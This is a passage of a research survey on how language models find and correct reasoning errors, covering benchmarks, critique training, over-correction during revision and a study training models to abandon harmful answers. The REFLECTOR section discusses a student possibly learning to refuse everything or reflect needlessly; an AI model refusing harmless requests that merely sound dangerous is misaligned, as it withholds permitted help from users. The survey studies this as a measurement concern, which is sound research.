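In 2023, models seemed much better at repairing errors than at finding them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. In one solution, PaLM 2 drops "hypochlorite" partway through sorting four words.

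People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. But when the researchers supplied the location and had a model continue from there, it corrected many wrong answers and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The models were also more likely to find fault with sound solutions when they judged each step separately, and more likely still when they reasoned about each step first. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each extra judgment is another chance to report a mistake. For example, a model that wrongly faults 5% of sound steps will reject about 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

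In one experiment, a small classifier trained on data from other domains found mistakes better than a prompted large model did. This is early evidence that error detection can transfer across subjects. But the classifier only had to locate mistakes, while a student trained on corrections also has to solve problems and write corrections.

A more recent experiment suggests that a model repairs its solutions better when it is told what is wrong as well as where. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had the model Nemotron 3 Super write 1,920 solutions to AIME 2026 problems, and a panel of models found possible defects in 877 of them. Nemotron then tried those problems again. It got 71.2% right when it saw only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when it also saw what was wrong and how serious it was. Some of the flagged solutions may already have had the right answer, so these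 percentages don't measure how often Nemotron corrected a wrong one.

### How well current models find errors

*ProcessBench* is a widely used test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a math solution or report that there is none. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists GPT-4o's early balanced F1 as 79.2% on grade-school problems but only 51.4% and 53.5% on the two hardest sets. Models the size of a typical student do worse. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B located the first error in 52.0% of faulty grade-school solutions and 33.0% of faulty olympiad-level ones. That test included no error-free solutions, so it can't show how often the model reports errors that aren't there.

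*Hard2Verify*, a harder successor to ProcessBench, contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians marked every step as right or wrong. Weak models accepted nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's balanced F1 for finding the first error was 58.0% on ProcessBench and 2.5% on Hard2Verify. Its other scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the faulty ones.

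Stronger models do far better at judging every step of these solutions. In the *Reasoning Jury* experiments, GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 had 73.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 69.5%. Opus 4.6 still missed 37.5% of the wrong steps.

Advanced proofs remain difficult to judge. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) gave models 888 proofs that experts had assessed. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the model also agreed with the experts on the reasons and the location of the error.

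| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at writing undergraduate-level proofs, but it rejected the smallest share of invalid ones. The models tested on proofs accepted too many invalid ones, whereas the programs in *VerifierBench* rejected too many valid outputs, so a model's bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another.

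Training can also bias a checker toward rejection. Kong and colleagues trained a checker on about 2,000 expert assessments, mostly of faulty proofs. They warn that such a set can make a checker reject too much, so they had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as sound examples. The same remedy would suit correction data, which already includes repaired solutions.

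Accuracy also varies by subject. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on grade-school math solutions from ProcessBench and on medical reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B found the first error in 45.9% of the faulty math solutions but only 17.8% of the faulty medical ones, while accepting over 98% of the sound solutions in both subjects. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less accurate in medicine than in math on both kinds of solution, dropping from 80.7% to 44.9% on faulty ones and from 79.3% to 33.3% on sound ones.

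An early error may look plausible until a later step exposes it, so the first step that looks wrong may not be where the error began. Wang and colleagues also checked whether each step properly supported the next. The added check raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on faulty medical solutions to 40.0% but lowered its acceptance of sound ones from 98.7% to 71.1%. The first error is also hard to locate in agents' work. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error only 65.8% of the time.

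### Missing one's own errors

In *Self-Correction Bench*, many models corrected errors in a user's message but missed the same errors in their own answers. Ken Tsui, who created the test, measures this "blind spot" as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is its own)/(accuracy when the error is the user's).

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of trivial errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, when they were in a user's message, but only 42.7% when they were in its own answer. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models not trained to reason at length.

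Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also found a pattern in two models' internal activity that distinguished their own errors from a user's. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity toward the pattern for a user's error raised its correction rate on grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

Training also helped. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 solutions written by reasoning models, which often correct themselves as they go. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model reached the right answer despite an error.

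| Error | Its own, before | Its own, after | User's, before | User's, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial mistakes | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| Mistakes inserted in grade-school solutions | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Models' real mistakes on harder problems | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

Overall, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Part of the reduction in the first two rows came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors, but it also got much better at correcting its own. Over 98% of the training solutions came from non-mathematical sources, so self-correction evidently transferred across subjects.

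This is only indirect evidence about training on corrections, because the training solutions were not corrections of Llama's drafts. The test also used only wrong answers, so it can't show whether the model became more likely to change right ones.

The blind spot probably explains only a small part of models' failures to correct their own natural mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They may not have known enough to correct the rest.

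### Training on critiques

A correction is meant for a faulty draft, but a critique can also confirm that an answer is sound. Training on critiques could therefore teach a student both to accept and to reject answers. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, GPT-4o judged about 56% of the 50,000 answers correct, so the student trained on many examples of each verdict.

Wang, Yue and Chen tested their Qwen2.5-Math-7B student outside mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 39.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 39.3% to 47.5% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. But about a third of the training data was not mathematics, so these subjects were not entirely new to it.

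On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the student trained on critiques scored 33.5%, up from 26.6% before training. A student trained on GPT-4o's own solutions scored 32.5%, so critiques helped only slightly more. On MT-Bench, which rates general conversation, the student trained on critiques scored 6.49, compared with 5.38 for the one trained on solutions.

The student did no better when trained on critiques of its own answers (an average of 55.1% across six math tests) than when trained on critiques of answers from the websites (57.1%). The tests scored the student's answers to new questions, so they don't measure whether it could tell a faulty answer from a sound one.

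In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (January 2026), Wang and colleagues asked the student whether a solution was correct, without implying that it was wrong, and kept critiques of both right and wrong solutions. In the main experiments, the student wrote the critiques itself. After this training on math problems, the 7B student's accuracy on GPQA, a set of science questions, rose from 47.1% to 48.7%. A student trained on its own correct solutions reached 48.5%, so learning to write critiques had almost no extra effect on these questions.

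The researchers then added reinforcement learning on math problems, with GPT-4o scoring each response from 0 to 10. They told GPT-4o to penalize invented errors heavily, which should discourage a student from rejecting everything. Accuracy on GPQA rose to 57.0%. This could mean that better reflection transfers to science, but the main comparison doesn't include a student trained the same way but rewarded only for right answers.

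Another reported measure, the "effective reflection ratio", is the share of reflection keywords that appear in responses with correct answers. On GPQA, it rose from 0.40 to 0.51 during reinforcement learning. However, the ratio can rise without any improvement in reflection, because it would equal the student's accuracy if every response contained the same number of these keywords.

### Abandoning a harmful answer

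In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students to stop partway through a harmful answer and change course. They focused on indirect requests, whose harmful purpose is hidden inside a seemingly harmless task. A student may be well into its answer before the harm becomes apparent.

They built each training example as follows:

1. The student answers an indirect request, and a program cuts the answer off after a random step.
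2. GPT-5 reads the partial answer and writes a reflection on what is wrong with it and what to do instead.
3. The student continues from the reflection to a safe ending.
4. The student trains on the opening, the reflection and the safe ending as one answer.

The first stage of training used 1,500 indirect requests and 500 ordinary instructions. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a harmless response scored 1 and a harmful one scored 0. A response that included a reflection gained another 0.3 if it ended harmlessly and lost 0.3 if it didn't.

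The table shows how often the students responded harmlessly to indirect requests. Only one type of request appeared in the training data.

| Student and requests | Before training | After learning from reflections | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, type used in training | 10.0% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three other types | 36.9% | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, type used in training | 8.7% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
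| Qwen2.5-7B, three other types | 35.1% | 86.9% | 92.7% |

The students improved greatly on types of request they were not trained on. Ma and colleagues got similar results when they trained Llama on each of the other three types instead.

It is less clear how much GPT-5's reflections helped the students. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the reflections instead, Llama's final score on the type used in training was 90.9%, almost as high as with GPT-5. The score was 87.9% after reinforcement learning with only an instruction to reflect and no examples from a stronger model. The examples made a larger difference on AdvGLUE, which tests understanding of deliberately altered text. Llama scored 68.3% with them and 54.2% without.

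The results also don't show whether the student abandons a harmful answer after starting it or refuses from the start. On a set of openly harmful requests, the average length of Llama's responses rose from 296 tokens to 392 after it learned from the reflections, then fell to 303 after reinforcement learning. It may have learned to refuse earlier rather than to recover from a harmful start. Having every student continue from the same harmful openings would distinguish the two.

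A student that refused every request would get a perfect score on all the safety tests. Llama didn't refuse everything, since its accuracy rose from 84.5% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 44.3% to 45.2% on MMLU-Pro. But those questions look nothing like harmful requests, so a stricter test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

The reward may encourage needless reflection, because the student gets the bonus whenever it reflects and ends with a harmless answer, even if it hadn't started a harmful one. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 45.2% to 42.2% and on AdvGLUE from 68.3% to 60.0%.

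### What researchers have tested directly

The table separates results for students trained on a stronger model's corrections, critiques or reflections from results for models trained in other ways.

| Transfer | Direct tests | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Across error types | New types of harmful request in *REFLECTOR* | None for errors in reasoning |
| Across subjects | First answers only, as in *Critique Fine-Tuning* | Tsui's fine-tuned Llama and the classifier of Tyen and colleagues |
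| From other models' outputs to its own | None that compares the same error in both places | Tsui's fine-tuned Llama |
| From flagging to acting | Location and repair of math errors in *SuperCorrect* | Repairs by models that received the error's location |

A student's ability to find errors and its ability to act on them need separate tests, because even the best student in *SuperCorrect* located many more errors than it repaired. *REFLECTOR* scores only the final response, so it doesn't show how often a student recognizes harm and continues anyway.

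None of these studies tests the whole claim. A full test would train a student on a stronger model's corrections in mathematics, then give it both sound and faulty answers to judge in another subject, including some of its own. The frozen copy in the Meta audit, which had not trained on corrections, did poorly on a similar task even within mathematics.

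## Over-correction and repeated rounds of revision

A student that revises its own answers can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This can do more damage than a reviewer's mistaken objection, which wastes someone's time. Whether revision is worthwhile depends on how often the student spoils a correct answer, how often it fixes a wrong one, and how many of its answers were wrong to begin with.

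### Four outcomes

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | Kept | Spoiled |
| Wrong before revision | Repaired | Still wrong |

In these terms, the harm rate H is spoiled/(kept + spoiled) and the recovery rate R is repaired/(repaired + still wrong). Revision therefore changes the first-answer accuracy, a, by

(1 − a)R − aH.

Suppose H is 5% and R is 40%, so the student is eight times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it gets 500 of 1,000 problems right at first, it fixes 200 answers and spoils 25, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 67.5%. If it gets 900 right at first, it has only 100 wrong answers to fix. It fixes 40 of them but spoils 45 right answers, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

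Suppose a student's first answers have accuracy a, and revision repairs a fraction R of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction H of the right ones. Gains and losses cancel when (1 − a)R = aH, so the break-even accuracy is R/(R + H). With R = 0.40 and H = 0.05, that is 88.9%. Revision helps a student below this level and hurts one above it. This calculation gives a spoiled answer the same weight as a missed repair. If a spoiled answer counts twice as much, the break-even accuracy falls to R/(R + 2H), or 80%.

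### Measured rates

Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models asked to reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback often became less accurate. This still holds for many open models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models check and revise their own answers on up to three tests: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (judging whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ.

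The table gives six of the combinations. The break-even figures follow from Zhang's counts.

| Model and test | First-answer accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 64.7% | +25.5 |
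| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 88.6% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate, and the larger one changed far fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. But the smaller model gained 25.5 points of accuracy while the larger one lost accuracy, because the smaller one had many more mistakes to correct.

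That gain is probably not typical. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured a first-answer accuracy of 71.0% on GSM8K for Llama3-8B, a slightly older model. Many of the models in Zhang's study scored oddly low on that test, perhaps because of tight length limits (one run allowed 256 tokens per answer). A second attempt gains a lot when something has held back the first. In the 2024 study, Llama3-8B spoiled 8.3% of its right answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2% and repaired 23.9%, so its break-even accuracy was 88.2%. It started above that, at 93.6%, and fell to 92.1%.

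Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise right and wrong answers collected from several models. With CoVe, a method in which the model writes and answers questions that test the draft, it corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. With RARR, which looks up evidence, the figures were 47.1% and 4.5%. Tie and colleagues conclude that both methods correct errors effectively with little misjudgment.

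The model's initial accuracy matters more than those rates. If Claude revised its own answers with CoVe at the same rates, its accuracy on GPQA's hard science questions would rise from 32.3% to about 51%. On two easier sets, where its first answers were right 81.3% and 88.3% of the time, it would gain about 0.2 points. Tie and colleagues also found that reasoning models, which tend to start with high accuracy, gained little from extra correction.

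The wording of the request changes both the harm rate and the recovery rate, usually in the same direction. For Llama3-8B, averaged over three tests, a prompt that encouraged confidence cut the harm rate from 9.1% to 3.8%, but it also cut the recovery rate from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt that told the model to look for errors raised the harm rate to 32.2% and the recovery rate to 48.7%. Zhang tried five prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and every prompt lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and the prompts that pushed models to change their answers added more spoiled answers than repaired ones.

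### Revising more than once

If a student keeps revising at constant rates, its accuracy moves toward the break-even level from either side. The researchers behind the 2024 measurements derived this in a later paper. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give the accuracy after t rounds as

L − (1 − H − R)ᵗ(L − a), where L = R/(R + H).

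With H at 5% and R at 40%, each round shrinks the gap between the student's accuracy and the limit L to 55% of its previous size. A student that starts at 50% rises to 67.5%, 77.1% and 82.4% over three rounds, while one that starts at 90% falls to 89.5%, 89.2% and 89.1%. Both eventually reach 88.9%, because the limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues checked this by giving Llama3-8B sets of starting answers that ranged from 0% to 100% right, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. With a perfect checker that stops revision as soon as an answer is right, H is zero and the limit is 100%.

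Constant rates are a strong assumption, though, because a student should repair its easiest mistakes first. Suppose half of the wrong answers are slips, which the student repairs 80% of the time, and the other half are on problems it can't solve. The first round is the same as before, with R at 40% and accuracy rising from 50% to 67.5%. But most of the remaining mistakes are now on problems the student can't solve. If spoiled answers are as easy to repair as slips, R drops to about 18% in the second round, and accuracy eventually levels off at 70.6%. A developer who measured only the first round and assumed its rates would stay constant would expect 88.9%. Even a perfect checker could raise accuracy only to 75%, because the student can't solve the other 25% of the problems.

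The evidence on this is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's rates stayed nearly constant from round to round, and accuracy curves calculated from one round closely matched those measured over five. Their prompt repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer. Several of the tests were also multiple-choice or yes-or-no, where a model that gives two options similar probability might well keep switching between them at a steady rate.

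The results in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* partly conflict with this. The paper compares how many wrong answers each of three models repaired in one revision with how many it repaired in up to three rounds of checking and solving again. The second column in the table shows how many would be repaired over three rounds if the one-revision rate stayed constant.

| Model | One revision | Three rounds at a constant rate | Three rounds, measured |
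|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.8% | 61% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 29.1% | 64% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 16.7% | 42% | 20.0% |

A constant repair rate describes the two weaker models fairly well. DeepSeek, which got 94% of the problems right at first, made nearly all its repairs in the first round. It had only 30 wrong answers to repair, so the evidence is weak, but we would expect this pattern if the remaining mistakes were the hard ones.

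More rounds do not reliably help in newer experiments either. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several solutions to each problem, criticizes and rewrites each one over several rounds, and then takes a vote. With eight solutions per problem on a set of 40 competition problems, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% with two rounds, 35.0% with three, 42.5% with four and 40.0% with five. Each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so much of this variation is noise, but there is no sign of steady improvement.

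Bilal and colleagues also tracked single solutions, and for some models and rounds the revisions broke more answers than they fixed. On a geometry problem whose answer is 28°, one of the eight solutions was right in the second and third rounds but changed to 112° in the fourth, and the critic didn't flag the error. In another solution, the critic objected to the right answer with an equation that would have made the angle −34°, but the model kept 28°. Five of the eight solutions ended at 28°, so the vote was still right. Voting protects the final answer as long as the solutions don't go wrong in the same way, but it multiplies the computation.

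### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* explains DeepSeek's poor recovery with what it calls the error depth hypothesis. It argues that strong models make few mistakes, but deep ones that are hard to correct, such as misreading the problem, while weak models make many shallow arithmetic mistakes that they can catch on a second look. If this is right, revision will become less useful as models improve, even apart from the break-even effect.

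The data for it are thin. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 mistakes in one revision, and the 95% confidence interval for its recovery rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. Three more repairs would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. When the models first had to say where the error was and then received that location as a hint, DeepSeek did repair three more, and its 26.7% was well above GPT-3.5's 15.5% and Claude's 12.8%. (The paper concludes that hints hurt every model, but its own figures contradict this for DeepSeek.)

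The evidence on how deep the mistakes were comes from the models' own descriptions of them. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its errors as calculation errors, compared with 37% for Claude and 22% for DeepSeek. By this measure Claude's mistakes were much deeper than GPT-3.5's, yet Claude repaired a slightly larger share of its own. DeepSeek's three percentages also can't be based on all 30 of its errors, because one of them is 44% and no whole number out of 30 rounds to that.

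A simpler explanation is that the problems DeepSeek gets wrong are harder. The same confound affected the comparison of GPT-4's success at correcting different models' drafts. A fair test would compare the models only on problems that all of them failed.

Other measurements support part of the hypothesis. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) tested a GPT-4 system on problems with known errors, whose types two people had checked. The system repaired 78.3% of arithmetic errors, 65.0% of gaps in logic and 54.2% of false premises, so deeper errors seem harder for the same model to repair. This doesn't establish that stronger models make a larger share of deeper errors. In the 2024 measurements on GSM8K, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models recovered less often than the smaller (7.5% against 14.5%), as did the larger of two DeepSeek models (3.7% against 5.6%). The larger Llama 3 model recovered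 slightly more often than the smaller (48.1% against 44.9%). Recovery rates differed far more between model families than between sizes within a family.

### Drafts that need no correction

Over-correction may begin in the training data. Most of the correction pipelines described so far use only failed drafts, so whenever the student's input includes a draft, the target answer differs from the draft's. The student could fit this data perfectly by learning to change every draft it sees.

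In 2024, Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on different kinds of drafts. In one version, the model received a question with a wrong answer and learned to write the right one. In another, it received the right answer and learned to repeat it. A third version mixed the two, and a baseline used questions without drafts.

| Test | Drafts in training | First answer | After revision | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
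|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 39.3% | 40.3% | 24.8% | 17.7% |
| GSM8K | Wrong only | 33.1% | 42.2% | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GSM8K | Right only | 30.3% | 34.2% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K | Mixed | 36.0% | 44.2% | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| MMLU | None | 48.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| MMLU | Wrong only | 47.6% | 27.4% | 94.9% | 47.6% |
| MMLU | Right only | 26.4% | 26.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MMLU | Mixed | 51.2% | 55.5% | 14.5% | 24.0% |
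| BoolQ | None | 63.6% | 63.8% | 24.2% | 42.8% |
| BoolQ | Wrong only | 58.8% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| BoolQ | Right only | 53.8% | 53.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| BoolQ | Mixed | 62.4% | 74.0% | 16.3% | 57.8% |

On BoolQ, the student trained on wrong drafts learned to reverse whatever answer the draft gave. Its recovery rate was 98.9%, but it also had a high harm rate, which a test made up only of wrong drafts would have missed. Students trained on right drafts learned to change almost nothing on BoolQ and MMLU. Training on a mixture of right and wrong drafts gave the best accuracy after revision on all three tests.

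GSM8K is the closest of the three to the corrections in this field, and the wrong drafts did no such damage there. The harm rate was lower than with no drafts. Knowing that an answer of $450,000 is wrong doesn't reveal the right figure, so the student can't succeed just by switching answers and has to work the problem again. Training on failed drafts alone is probably most dangerous where there are few possible answers, as when the answer is a verdict of "right" or "wrong".

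Over-correction can happen in mathematics too. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, training only on successful revisions raised the harm rate on MATH to 35.4%. Adding examples in which both answers were right sharply reduced the harm rate but halved the recovery rate. Adding such examples to the wrong-right pairs stopped the model from changing any answers.

The best proportion is therefore uncertain. Yang and colleagues varied the share of right drafts on BoolQ, with the total amount of data fixed and three training runs for each mixture. As the share rose, the harm rate and the recovery rate both fell steadily, and accuracy after revision peaked at a share of about 40%. That figure is only a reasonable starting point for a search, because it comes from a yes-or-no test, a small model from 2023, and targets taken from an answer key rather than from a corrector. Adding ordinary question-and-answer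 examples to the mixture also restored the first-answer accuracy that the students had lost.

A correction pipeline can add examples of correct drafts with little extra work. The developer has already sampled these drafts and thrown them away, and can write the target ("the draft is correct") without using the stronger model. But an answer check also passes drafts that reach the right result by luck despite faulty reasoning. Training a student to leave those unchanged teaches it to approve bad work, so unchanged drafts need a check on their reasoning as much as corrections do.

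### Ways to limit the harm

The surest way to protect correct answers is to leave them unrevised. With code, the student can run the tests first and revise only the programs that fail, so it breaks a correct program only when a test is faulty. Without tests, the decision to revise has to rely on signals such as the model's confidence. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise it, using token probabilities, the margin between "yes" and "no", and signs of bad formatting.

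Gating works well in some cases and fails in others. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything, and 86.0% with the gate. On Corr2Cause, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%. A gate has to predict whether revision will fix a wrong answer, which is harder than detecting that the answer is wrong. Zhang then picked one policy for each model and test: never revise, always revise, or use the gate. With these choices, accuracy ended below that of the first answers in 10 of 82 cases, compared with 39 when the models always revised.

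The typical benefit is small, however. In a separate tally, the full gates' median gain over first answers was 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.3 on Corr2Cause and 0.1 on GSM8K. Even these gains may be overstated, because Zhang could not confirm for every result that the gate's training questions were separate from the test questions.

Another approach is to make the reviser cautious. One of Zhang's prompts told the model to keep its answer unless it found a concrete contradiction. Olmo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers on GSM8K before and after this check, so revision introduced no errors but also fixed none.

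Making small edits is a less drastic form of caution. Wu and colleagues' system requests the smallest fix that will work when it classifies an error as mild, and rewrites everything from the faulty step only when the error looks severe. Small edits should leave correct lines intact, which fits the code experiments, where a student trained to replace its programs with unrelated solutions seemed to break working ones. But Wu and colleagues did not ablate this feature on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

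They did test stopping rules. After each round, the system gives the answer an error score between 0 and 1. The score combines disagreement among five fresh solutions, the model's stated confidence in each step, and a check that each step follows from the last. Four rules then apply:

- If the score has changed by less than 0.05, stop.
- If the answer has returned to what it was two rounds earlier, stop and use the version with the lowest score.
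- If the score has risen by more than 0.1, go back to the previous version.
- Stop after three rounds in any case.

With all the rules, the system scored 79.8% on its 440 problems. Removing the component that applies the stopping rules lowered the score to 76.7%, and removing only the return to the previous version lowered it to 77.1%. The score was 73.4% with one round of revision, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four, so a limit of two or three rounds gives nearly all the benefit.

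Wu and colleagues also report that the stopping component cut over-correction from 17.5% to 8.2%. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because they count an over-correction whenever the system's own error score rises, even if the answer did not get worse. The rule about going back acts on the same score used to judge whether it worked. The first rule also has a weakness, because the score can be stable when a model is confidently stuck on a wrong answer.

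Prompts, gates and stopping rules control when the student revises, but training can make it better at revising. In the last stage of SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues reward the second attempt with

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally greater than 1. Keeping a right answer earns 1 and staying wrong earns 0. A repair earns 1 + α, while spoiling a right answer costs α. The student therefore has a reason to attempt repairs and a strong reason to leave sound work alone.

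On MATH, SCoRe cut the harm rate from 30.0% to 2.3% and raised the recovery rate from 9.7% to 14.5%. On HumanEval, it cut the harm rate from 9.1% to 5.7% and raised the recovery rate from 17.1% to 31.9%. Without the α term, first answers on MATH were just as good, but revision added 2.6 points instead of 4.4, so the term evidently helps, though most of the benefit comes from the rest of the method. Like the mixed drafts, this kind of training can improve both rates, whereas changing the prompt mostly improves one at the expense of the other. It needs known answers only during training. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one revision, and they warn that later rounds may be less effective.

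### Revising again and retraining again

Revising an answer several times changes only that answer, not the student's weights. The student may fix in the third round a mistake it introduced in the second. Errors accumulate only until each round corrects as many answers as it spoils.

Retraining on a false correction changes the student itself, so the error can affect every later answer, including the drafts for the next round. The next round won't automatically undo the damage, because a checker that passed one false correction will probably pass others like it.

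The data can also get worse as the student improves, because the drafts that still fail are harder to correct. Suppose a corrector properly repairs 500 of 1,000 failed drafts, and 20 false corrections also pass the check. About 4% of the resulting data is false. If the next 1,000 failures are harder and it repairs only 250, while another 20 false corrections pass, about 7% of the new data is false. These numbers are invented, but the share of failed programs that ChatGPT could repair did fall from 50% to 35% in the second round of personalised distillation.

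Retraining may also strengthen a habit of over-correction. Kumar and colleagues measured a harm rate of 35.4% after three rounds of collecting successful revisions and retraining on them. When the data included right-to-right examples, the rate after three rounds was 4.1%. They report only the final results, so it is unclear whether the harm grew with each round. Their model also wrote its own revisions. A stronger corrector would write better ones, but if the pipeline kept only failed drafts, the student would still never see a correct answer left unchanged.

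A developer can watch for over-correction by counting how many correct drafts the student spoils after each round of retraining. The drafts should come from the current student as well as from a fixed set. Kumar and colleagues found that training on pairs of wrong and right answers raised a model's success at repairing another model's programs for MBPP problems from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, it spoiled more programs than it repaired, and its accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Before the training, revising its own programs had raised its accuracy by 3.0 points.
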